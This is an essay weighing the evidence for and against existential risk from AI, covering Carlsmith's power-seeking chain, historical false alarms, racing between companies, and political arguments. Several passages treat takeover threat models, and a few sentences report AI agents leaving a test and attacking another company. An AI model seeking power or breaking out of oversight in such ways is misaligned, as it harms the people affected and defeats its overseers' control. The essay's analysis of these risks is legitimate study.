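Many people dismiss as absurd the idea that AI could kill everyone. The best version of their argument is that clever people have often argued for astonishing conclusions, and most of those arguments contained a mistake. When a long chain of reasoning ends in human extinction, they can therefore say that a hidden mistake is more likely than extinction, even if they can't find the mistake.

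Philosophers have argued in the same way about other subjects. In 1939 G. E. Moore answered sceptics who doubted the external world by holding up his hands. He was more certain that he had hands than he was of any premise in the sceptics' arguments, so he concluded that one of the premises was false. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Carl Sagan later popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

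Moore's reply is hard to apply to AI because he could see his hands, whereas nobody can see that humanity will survive the century. Hume's rule is easier to apply because it compares two probabilities. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 very hard-to-believe claims are true, and that people can find a convincing argument for 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. There would then be 95 convincing arguments for true claims and 4,995 for false ones, so less than 2% of convincing arguments would be right. If 5,000 of the claims were true, half would be right. Hume's rule therefore gives a strong reason to doubt AI catastrophe only if the prior probability of catastrophe is very low.

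Ordinary evidence can also support an extraordinary claim. Richard Price replied to Hume that we believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, even though any particular result was extremely improbable beforehand. We believe it because the newspaper would hardly ever print those numbers by mistake. Predictions of the end of the world are less credible, since people often make them and have been wrong every time so far.

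### Multiplying the steps

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most doomsday scenarios rely on "compounding assumptions", for example that superintelligence is possible, that it escapes human control and that it decides to destroy humanity. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a chain of this kind. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build powerful AI that makes and carries out plans, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in very harmful ways, a 40% chance that this would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these probabilities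 give about 5%.

Small errors at each step make a large difference to the product. If every figure were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If the first five were 10 points higher and the last step were certain, it would be 13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying probabilities can also give far too low an answer when the steps are related. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican nominee, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, and so more likely to survive the rest. If Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance at each stage or a weak one with a 10% chance, his chance at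 each stage taken alone was still 50%, but his chance of surviving all six was about 27%.

The steps towards an AI catastrophe could be related in the same way. If AI is harder to control than engineers expect, a system is more likely to seek power and people are less likely to stop it. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened, though it is difficult to imagine that situation well.

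There may also be more than one route to the same harm. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a sceptic who says that AI becomes an existential risk only if a series of conditions all hold, and that a failure "at any point would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI is already harmful and that even a benign system is a disaster in the wrong hands. Their reply shows that AI can do damage without meeting all of those conditions, but not that it can cause extinction that way.

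A better reply is that if a step in one route to extinction fails, the other routes remain possible. If three independent routes each have a 5% probability, the total is about 14%. If all three would instead happen in exactly the same circumstances, the total is still 5%. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He sees the fundamental danger in the power that superintelligence would give people, and in how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies.

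One can also describe survival as a chain of steps. If humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one for 50 years is only 61%. Breaking a prediction into many steps doesn't by itself make it improbable, and a sceptic still has to defend the probability assigned to each step.

### Whose common sense

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to start with. According to Econlib (2005), the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid effectively answered that priors should come from common sense. Beckstead (2013) develops a modern version in *Common sense as a prior*, recommending that you believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. As a rough guide, he suggests the top 10% of people with an education like that of America's most prestigious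 universities. He prefers signs of trustworthiness that many people accept, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots.

Beckstead gives more weight to what impressive people conclude than to whether they can defend it. If the world's cleverest creationist debated an ordinary student who believed in evolution, the student would lose, but he shouldn't change his mind, because somebody could out-argue him whichever side he took. Beckstead recommends testing an unusual view by trying to convince a range of impressive people of it, which is harder than out-arguing them.

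In 2013 he thought that effective altruists, and people who think like them, should not be highly confident in many of their more unusual views. Since then, the view that AI might cause extinction has done fairly well on his test. Hinton and Bengio came to hold it, and many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey take it seriously. Near-certainty of doom has done much worse. His method therefore now supports taking the danger seriously, but gives little support to Kokotajlo's estimate of 80%.

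The method has a weakness when applied to AI risk. Beckstead expects people to try harder to be accurate when mistakes will soon hurt them than when the consequences are distant. Trustworthy people may therefore have sensible views about their own businesses but careless ones about a danger nobody has faced yet. This doesn't justify others in trusting their own hunches instead, unless they have reason to think those hunches are better.

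In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes being unable to tell true arguments from false ones. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots, who were just as persuasive and contradicted one another. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to us as true ones, an argument's convincingness has a likelihood ratio of 1, and we should keep our prior.

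A reader who is convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares, then by Barnett and colleagues, and then by Yudkowsky and Soares again is in much the same position as Alexander was with Velikovsky. Alexander could defer to the professors of archaeology because they broadly agreed that Velikovsky was wrong. AI researchers don't agree about extinction, so deferring to them leaves a reader uncertain. Alexander also acknowledges that people who take strange arguments seriously fall for bad ones more often, but that only they can discover that a basic belief is mistaken.

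### Rules that are almost always right

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", Alexander imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The second group is right 99.9% of the time and never raises a false alarm, so successive queens promote its members until nobody else is left to ask, and then the volcano erupts.

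The rock's message is the same every year, so it is an excellent guide to how often the volcano erupts but useless for telling which year will be the exception. The same is true of the rule that no technology ever destroys the world. The rule may justify a low prior, but repeating it after a worrying test result adds no information.

Relying on a rule of thumb can also create false confidence. If we start out 99.9% sure that there is no danger, and two experts reassure us, we may become even more sure. But if both experts are privately relying on the same rule we started with, we should stay at 99.9%.

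A good adviser would still raise many false alarms, but her warnings could be well worth heeding. If she gave a warning before 90% of eruptions and in 2% of quiet years, there would be about 22 false alarms for every correct warning. The chance of an eruption after a warning would be only about 4%, but that is more than 40 times the usual chance. The queen should evacuate the island if doing so would cause less than 4% of the harm an eruption would.

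### Counting false alarms

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that people expected to destroy civilisation, and ends the list with AI. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* summarises an argument by Ryan Briggs, who points out that people have long predicted the end of the world or its total upheaval, sometimes brought about by gods, and that as far as we know they have always been wrong.

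A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace can be used to estimate how low a probability past false alarms justify. After n failed predictions and no successes, the estimated chance that the next one comes true is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 100 failed predictions of apocalypse, that is about 1%, which is higher than the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction by AI. Reaching 0.38% would take more than 260 failures. The rule also treats every prediction as equally credible, although a prophecy is very different from a forecast based on laboratory tests.

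The result depends on which cases go into the list. Nuclear war and global warming could still do enormous harm, so warnings about them are not yet false alarms. Other warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is a better example of a false alarm, but it concerned misuse, so the fact that it proved wrong is weak evidence about extinction.

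People who favour precaution choose their cases too. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most cases in its reports on early warnings are ones where nobody acted on the warnings. To correct the imbalance, it included a chapter on alleged false alarms in its 2013 report. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, address the common claim that precaution leads to regulation of minor or non-existent risks. Irish Environment puts the number of alleged false alarms investigated in the agency's report at 88. According to BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'*, the report found that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are rarely false.

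That is a useful answer to people who assume that most warnings are hysteria, although the agency's job is environmental protection and the answer depends heavily on what it counts as a false alarm. It doesn't show that warnings of extinction are usually right. A pesticide can harm bees without threatening humanity, and every prediction of human extinction whose deadline has passed was wrong.

Any past prediction of human extinction that we can look back on must have failed, since nobody would be here to record a success. Some philosophers think that our survival is no evidence of how large past risks were, because we could not have observed anything else. Others disagree, and compare us to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He couldn't have observed his own death either, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

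Even on the second view, survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten dangerous technologies if each had a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a 99% chance if each had a 0.1% chance. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing humanity survive all ten, still give the more dangerous one a probability of about 26%. Smaller disasters are a better guide because people survive to count them.

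Sceptics have also been wrong about technology. In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers why people cite a single failed prediction as an argument against worrying about AI. He thinks that showing an opponent could be wrong does little for their case, but suggests that they may be reminding listeners of many other failures. His examples are the claims that no heavier-than-air flying machine is possible and that the world needs perhaps five computers, both made by people who expected too little of a technology.

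In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases, as starting points for estimating the risk from AI more capable than humans. He accepts that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Grouping it with failed predictions of apocalypse gives a low starting probability, while grouping it with the arrival of a more capable species gives a much higher one. Forecasters call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's example with one of its own.

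### The common-sense case for worry

Many people find it obvious that building something more capable than oneself is dangerous. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) calls this the "second species" argument. Humans control the world more than any other species does because our intelligence lets us coordinate and use technology. If AIs become better than us at both and don't want to obey us, we might lose control to them.

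Ngo thinks this simple version relies on vague concepts and intuitions, so he defends four more specific claims. He sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. This turns the intuition into a chain of claims like those whose probabilities sceptics multiply together.

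AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists three objections to the argument. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. Second, "cognitive abilities" is a broad term, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. Third, humans may owe their dominance more to culture, which lets us store and share what we learn, than to individual intelligence. The first two show that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. The third is less reassuring, because AIs can also exchange information, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

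Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, tries to avoid assumptions about what AIs will want. Every powerful system so far, such as a court or a search engine, needs people to keep it running. AI may allow powerful systems that don't. People can improve such systems by trial and error at every level, which they can't do with human minds. The humans who use these systems will therefore probably gain power within years or decades. Flint argues that existential risk has grown along with human power over the past few thousand years, so we should expect a sudden gain in power to increase that risk again, whether or not people later lose control. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly acquires vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

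This argument is hard to dismiss as science fiction, and it covers misuse as well as loss of control. Its weakest part is the historical premise. Much of the increase in existential risk came from a few technologies, above all nuclear weapons, while other gains in power made people safer from famine and disease. Flint accepts that some increases in power have reduced the risk, and claims only that they usually increase it. His argument also gives no estimate of how large the danger is, so it is a better reason to pay attention to AI than to accept any particular probability.

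Flint adds that companies were deploying AI as fast as ordinary economic incentives led them to, which suggested that nobody was choosing a safe pace. That claim was easier to make in 2021 than in 2026, when OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next one. But Flint had already noted that departing from the commercial pace wouldn't be enough to show that the actual pace was safe.

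### When intuitions conflict

The record of failed predictions of apocalypse is a reason to start with a low probability for any new one. The second-species argument and Flint's argument are reasons to think that AI differs from most items on the list, since few of the others involved building something that could outthink us. A sensible person can accept both kinds of common sense and conclude that an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a random prophecy but far from certain.

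Common sense can also place a burden of proof on people who say AI is safe. Navaie argues that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if it were wrong. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If a model behaves well 99.9% of the time, its safety depends mostly on what it does in the other 0.1%. If "AI will kill everyone" is an extraordinary claim, so is "we can reliably control machines much more capable than ourselves", because nobody has done it before.

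Events since 2025 have changed what sounds absurd. A few years ago, most people would have laughed at a story in which hundreds of AI agents left a test together and attacked another company. Now that this has happened, sounding like a film is no longer a good reason to dismiss a similar story about the near future. But familiarity can also mislead, as it does in an availability cascade, where a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it.

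Carlsmith's chain helps show how large the change should be. His first two steps are that people will be able to build powerful AI with plans of its own, and that they will want to. If the last two years had convinced someone that both were certain, the product of the probabilities in the chain would rise from 5% to about 10%. To go much higher, they would also have to raise their estimates for the later steps. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that AIs will act against people's wishes, but people noticed and contained it, so it provides little evidence about whether such a failure could grow until nobody could reverse it.

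## Politics and competition as evidence

An AI system can't harm anyone unless somebody builds and runs it. Competitive racing, the prospect of profit and weak rules make that more likely, so facts about them are first-order evidence of danger. People also use politics as higher-order evidence when they disbelieve a warning because of who gave it.

### Where competition enters an estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers why anyone would release a system that will later seek power against people's wishes. Many incentives favour safety, since nobody wants a product that obviously misbehaves and failures are expensive. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore worries most about systems that do well in tests and look profitable. He imagines that scientists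 have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections in return for food. People who knew the risks would still find it hard to keep the chimpanzees in the laboratory during a pandemic, or when their rivals were already using them.

Competition matters most to the fourth of his six steps, where he puts a 65% chance on some deployed systems seeking power in very harmful ways. He expects the less responsible developers to take the risk, and others to feel they must do the same or fall behind. He goes no higher mainly because smaller failures should give some warning, and because companies badly want to avoid mistakes costing a trillion dollars.

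Someone convinced that racing makes this step certain should replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product of the whole chain from about 5% to about 8%. To go higher, they would have to argue that racing affects other steps too. It might, since racing leaves companies less time to make systems safe and governments less time to correct failures. Carlsmith gives 40% to safe systems being difficult to build and 40% to a failure growing until it disempowers humanity. If racing raised both of these to 50%, and the 65% to 75%, the product would be about 9%.

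Carlsmith also doubts that competition always makes products dangerous. Drug companies gain a lot from being first, but they still test their drugs, perhaps because regulation and lawsuits keep standards up. Evidence of a race is therefore much more worrying when there is also evidence that nothing similar restrains AI companies.

The number of developers matters as well. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of deploying one. If their decisions are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. If a single developer halves its own chance, the total falls only to 63%, but if all ten do, it falls to 40%. (This understates what a leading developer can do alone, because it will probably reach dangerous capabilities before the others.)

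### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

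The policy cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused and the rest did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

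In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. It had hoped clear test results would persuade others to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show the risk was high either. It had also hoped governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company, but it found "an anti-regulatory political climate".

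Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the announcement was meant to show that Anthropic is "open for business". She and Anthropic disagree about the company's motives, but on both accounts commercial pressure weakened a safety rule, so the change is good evidence that competition affects safety. The evidence that political pressure also contributed is weaker. NDTV notes that in the same week the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. But that dispute was about how the government could use existing models, and the policy is so long that Anthropic had probably been working on it for some time.

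The withdrawal increased the danger only if Anthropic might have kept the pledge. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company will one day be unable to make its next model safe. If it would have trained the model anyway in 40% of such cases with the pledge, and will do so in 70% without it, the withdrawal raised the chance that it trains an unsafe model from 12% to 21%. If it would always have rewritten the pledge in such cases, the danger is unchanged and outsiders have only learned of it earlier.

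The withdrawal is also higher-order evidence about Anthropic's other promises. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because Anthropic did introduce stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in 2025, as the old policy required. But that promise was fairly easy to keep, so keeping it is weak evidence that the company would keep harder ones. Anthropic also revised the new policy three times by the end of May 2026, which shows how easily a company can change rules it sets for itself.

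### Slowing down alone

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested early in 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

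This shows that one company can slow down for a while, and that its investors won't necessarily punish it. But the rise in the share price is weak evidence that they welcomed the delay. Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and these may have excited some buyers. A six-week delay is also very different from stopping until a model is safe, although Anthropic said that it might extend the delay in January.

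In the same announcement, Amodei says he wants an industry-wide rule that developers must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The company may simply want to test the idea on a small scale first, but the shorter wait is also what one would expect if competition limits how careful a single company can be.

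### An accord and a rivalry

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could in principle solve this problem, since it applies to several leading developers at once. But it is voluntary and unenforceable. A company would pay $10 million a year for outside audits that earned it $50 million in goodwill. But if an auditor then recommended delaying a product worth $2 billion, the goodwill would be far too small to make the company agree. Such an accord may produce useful information about risks but fail when safety is expensive.

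Whether the accord should make us more or less worried depends on what we expected. Someone who thought a binding law was likely in 2026 should probably be more worried after seeing a voluntary agreement, while someone who expected no agreement should be slightly less worried.

Governments compete too, and no court can force them to keep their agreements. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to stay ahead in military technology. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination on AI, citing the poor record on climate change. He also points out that people have often risked their lives for national strength or military victory, so leaders might accept a gamble that could kill them too.

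A government can race even if its rival is not racing. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The United States was ahead, and it kept building missiles. Therefore, if people with power believe an American official's claim that China is about to overtake the US in AI, the claim is evidence of danger even if it is false.

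Rivals can cooperate when neither gains from the dangerous option. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A limit on training more capable systems would be much harder to agree on, because each country would gain by secretly breaking it.

People who fear AI cite the rivalry with China as a cause of danger, while people who oppose regulation cite it as a reason not to slow down. Both can be right. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, but it also makes acting alone riskier, because a country that slows down may lose its lead to another that is no more careful. A government considering a rule has to weigh both effects.

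### Dismissing the messenger

President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times. China might well benefit if American companies slowed down, but a rival can benefit from a true warning too. If engineers find a crack in a fighter jet's wing and the air force grounds the jet, enemy pilots benefit even though the crack is real. For Trump's claim to be evidence against the danger, he would have to show that China was behind the warnings, or that the people giving them would have done so whether or not they believed them. Amodei's worries in 2013, before there was an AI race with China, make that hard to believe.

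The remark is better evidence about what the government will do. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax is less likely to sign strict rules, so if strict rules would reduce the risk from AI, his disbelief raises it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase suggests that people who warn about AI form an industry with its own money and careers to protect. Some do, but venture capitalists also have interests in AI. Stauffer (2026) raises a similar suspicion in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, a post on a conservative blog, noting that the warnings coincided with a push for regulation. The timing is almost no evidence of insincerity, because people who sincerely fear something usually warn about it and ask for action together. For example, a doctor who announces a measles outbreak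 will probably recommend vaccination at the same time.

Critics on the left have also questioned the origins of the ideas. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They trace it through several later movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and think the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist both among people who build AGI and among those who want to make it safe.

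Even if this history is correct, it doesn't tell us how likely a catastrophe is. Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and his methods still work. The history may help us notice what a group tends to overlook. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly says that when people fear extinction, the livelihoods they have in mind often exclude those in the global South. That is a good reason to look for neglected harms, but not to judge other harms less likely.

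Gebru and Torres also make an argument about the danger itself. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. This is a reason to worry about AGI regardless of who first wanted to build it.

Other critics point to funding. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was helping pay for fellows working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. A Washington Post article that year, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". If one donor supports many of the people giving a warning, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, although each of them may have good reasons.

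Carlsmith wrote his report while working for Open Philanthropy, and he acknowledges part of this problem. He says the people he talks to most about AI risks are "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that he has tried to allow for this but finds it hard. His funding is a reason to check his estimates carefully. Because he gives a separate figure and reasons for each step, readers who distrust him can replace any figure with their own, which they couldn't do if he had only said the danger was serious.

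AI companies and their leaders also fund political groups with opposing views on AI regulation. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

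Neither sum is much evidence of how dangerous AI is. Anthropic might have paid because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted rules that would favour it over its rivals. The backers of Leading the Future might think AI is safe, or that it is dangerous but falling behind China would be worse, or they might only want to protect their investments. The spending matters more for its effects than as evidence. If it helps elect legislators who weaken good rules or pass bad ones, it makes AI more dangerous whatever the donors believe.

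### The distraction argument

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cite wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. In their view, companies use alarming research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

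Hanna and Bender claim that the danger of extinction is imaginary and that discussing it does harm. They support the first claim by comparing language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. The comparison is less accurate now than when they published it in early 2024, because language models can now break into a company's servers.

Their claim about distraction could be true even if the danger is real, because distraction is a drawback of acting on a danger and doesn't affect how likely the danger is. If a fire brigade spends so much time preparing for forest fires that it neglects kitchen fires, it should change its schedule, but the neglect is not evidence about how likely a forest fire is.

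In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from today's real harms, in order to assess it. The first premise is that this discussion has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from today's real harms.

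For each effect, they consider whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but powerful industries usually are, and tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. As for politicians, Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems.

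Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk needn't reduce attention to another, and people who worry about AI in general may worry about more of its effects. They accept that there could be some trade-offs, since a measure such as removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent extinction, but they conclude that there is little evidence of distraction.

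I find Swoboda and colleagues' criticism of the second premise more convincing than their treatment of the first. They found little evidence that companies direct discussion towards future risks, but in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI directed it that way in essays and before the United Nations. Strauss and colleagues also found that AI companies publish very little research on harm from products in use. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so readers should check whether the examples are typical, though the examples are easy to verify.

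### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

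People who read about existential threats became more convinced that AI could cause them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less convinced that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they became more convinced of it, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, which gives the clearest comparison, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

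In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance, and the published figures are hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. Reading a few headlines about existential threats could therefore still distract people slightly from immediate harms, but a large effect is unlikely, at least in the first few minutes.

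*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* likewise concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

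Whether warnings of extinction take legislators' time away from current harms is the more important question, because legislators can't add time as freely as survey respondents can raise their ratings. A respondent can give two dangers 9 out of 10 each, but a committee with time for four hearings on AI has to divide them. Suppose all four used to cover current harms. If the warnings lead the committee to add four hearings on extinction, current harms lose nothing. If it still holds four and divides them equally, current harms lose half their time. The legislators might express the same concern about current harms in both cases, so a survey wouldn't reveal the difference.

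Researchers could test this by counting hearings, bills, staff and budgets before and after a surge in warnings, and comparing AI with another technology that had no such surge. The existing evidence is mostly examples. Swoboda and colleagues mention that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers. At least some legislators were therefore aware of the problem, though awareness doesn't always prevent distraction.

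### Agreement within and across camps

Views on AI have begun to follow party lines in the United States. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023 and less worried in 2026. When people adopt their party's position, further agreement within the party adds very little evidence about AI risk.

Suppose a party's leaders will call AI dangerous with probability 0.6 if it is dangerous and 0.3 if it isn't. Their warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises a 10% probability of danger to about 18%. If a hundred legislators then repeat the warning out of loyalty, the probability stays at about 18%.

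Suppose also that the rival party dislikes agreeing with the first, so it will join in the first party's warning with probability 0.3 if AI is dangerous and only 0.05 if it isn't. If both parties give the warning, the combined ratio is 12, and the probability of danger rises to 57%. If the rival rejects the warning, the probability falls only from 18% to 14%, because the rival would probably have rejected it anyway. Agreement between opponents can therefore be strong evidence even when their disagreement is weak evidence.

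Agreement between political opponents is evidence for a claim only if they agree on that claim. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, and others states' powers. The vote is good evidence that both parties opposed the ban, but almost no evidence that they feared losing control of AI.

Who brought the opponents together also matters. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. They seldom agree about politics, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain both signatures. But the Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and a campaign has good reason to seek out an unusual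 pair of supporters. We would learn more if we knew how many people in each party had refused to sign.
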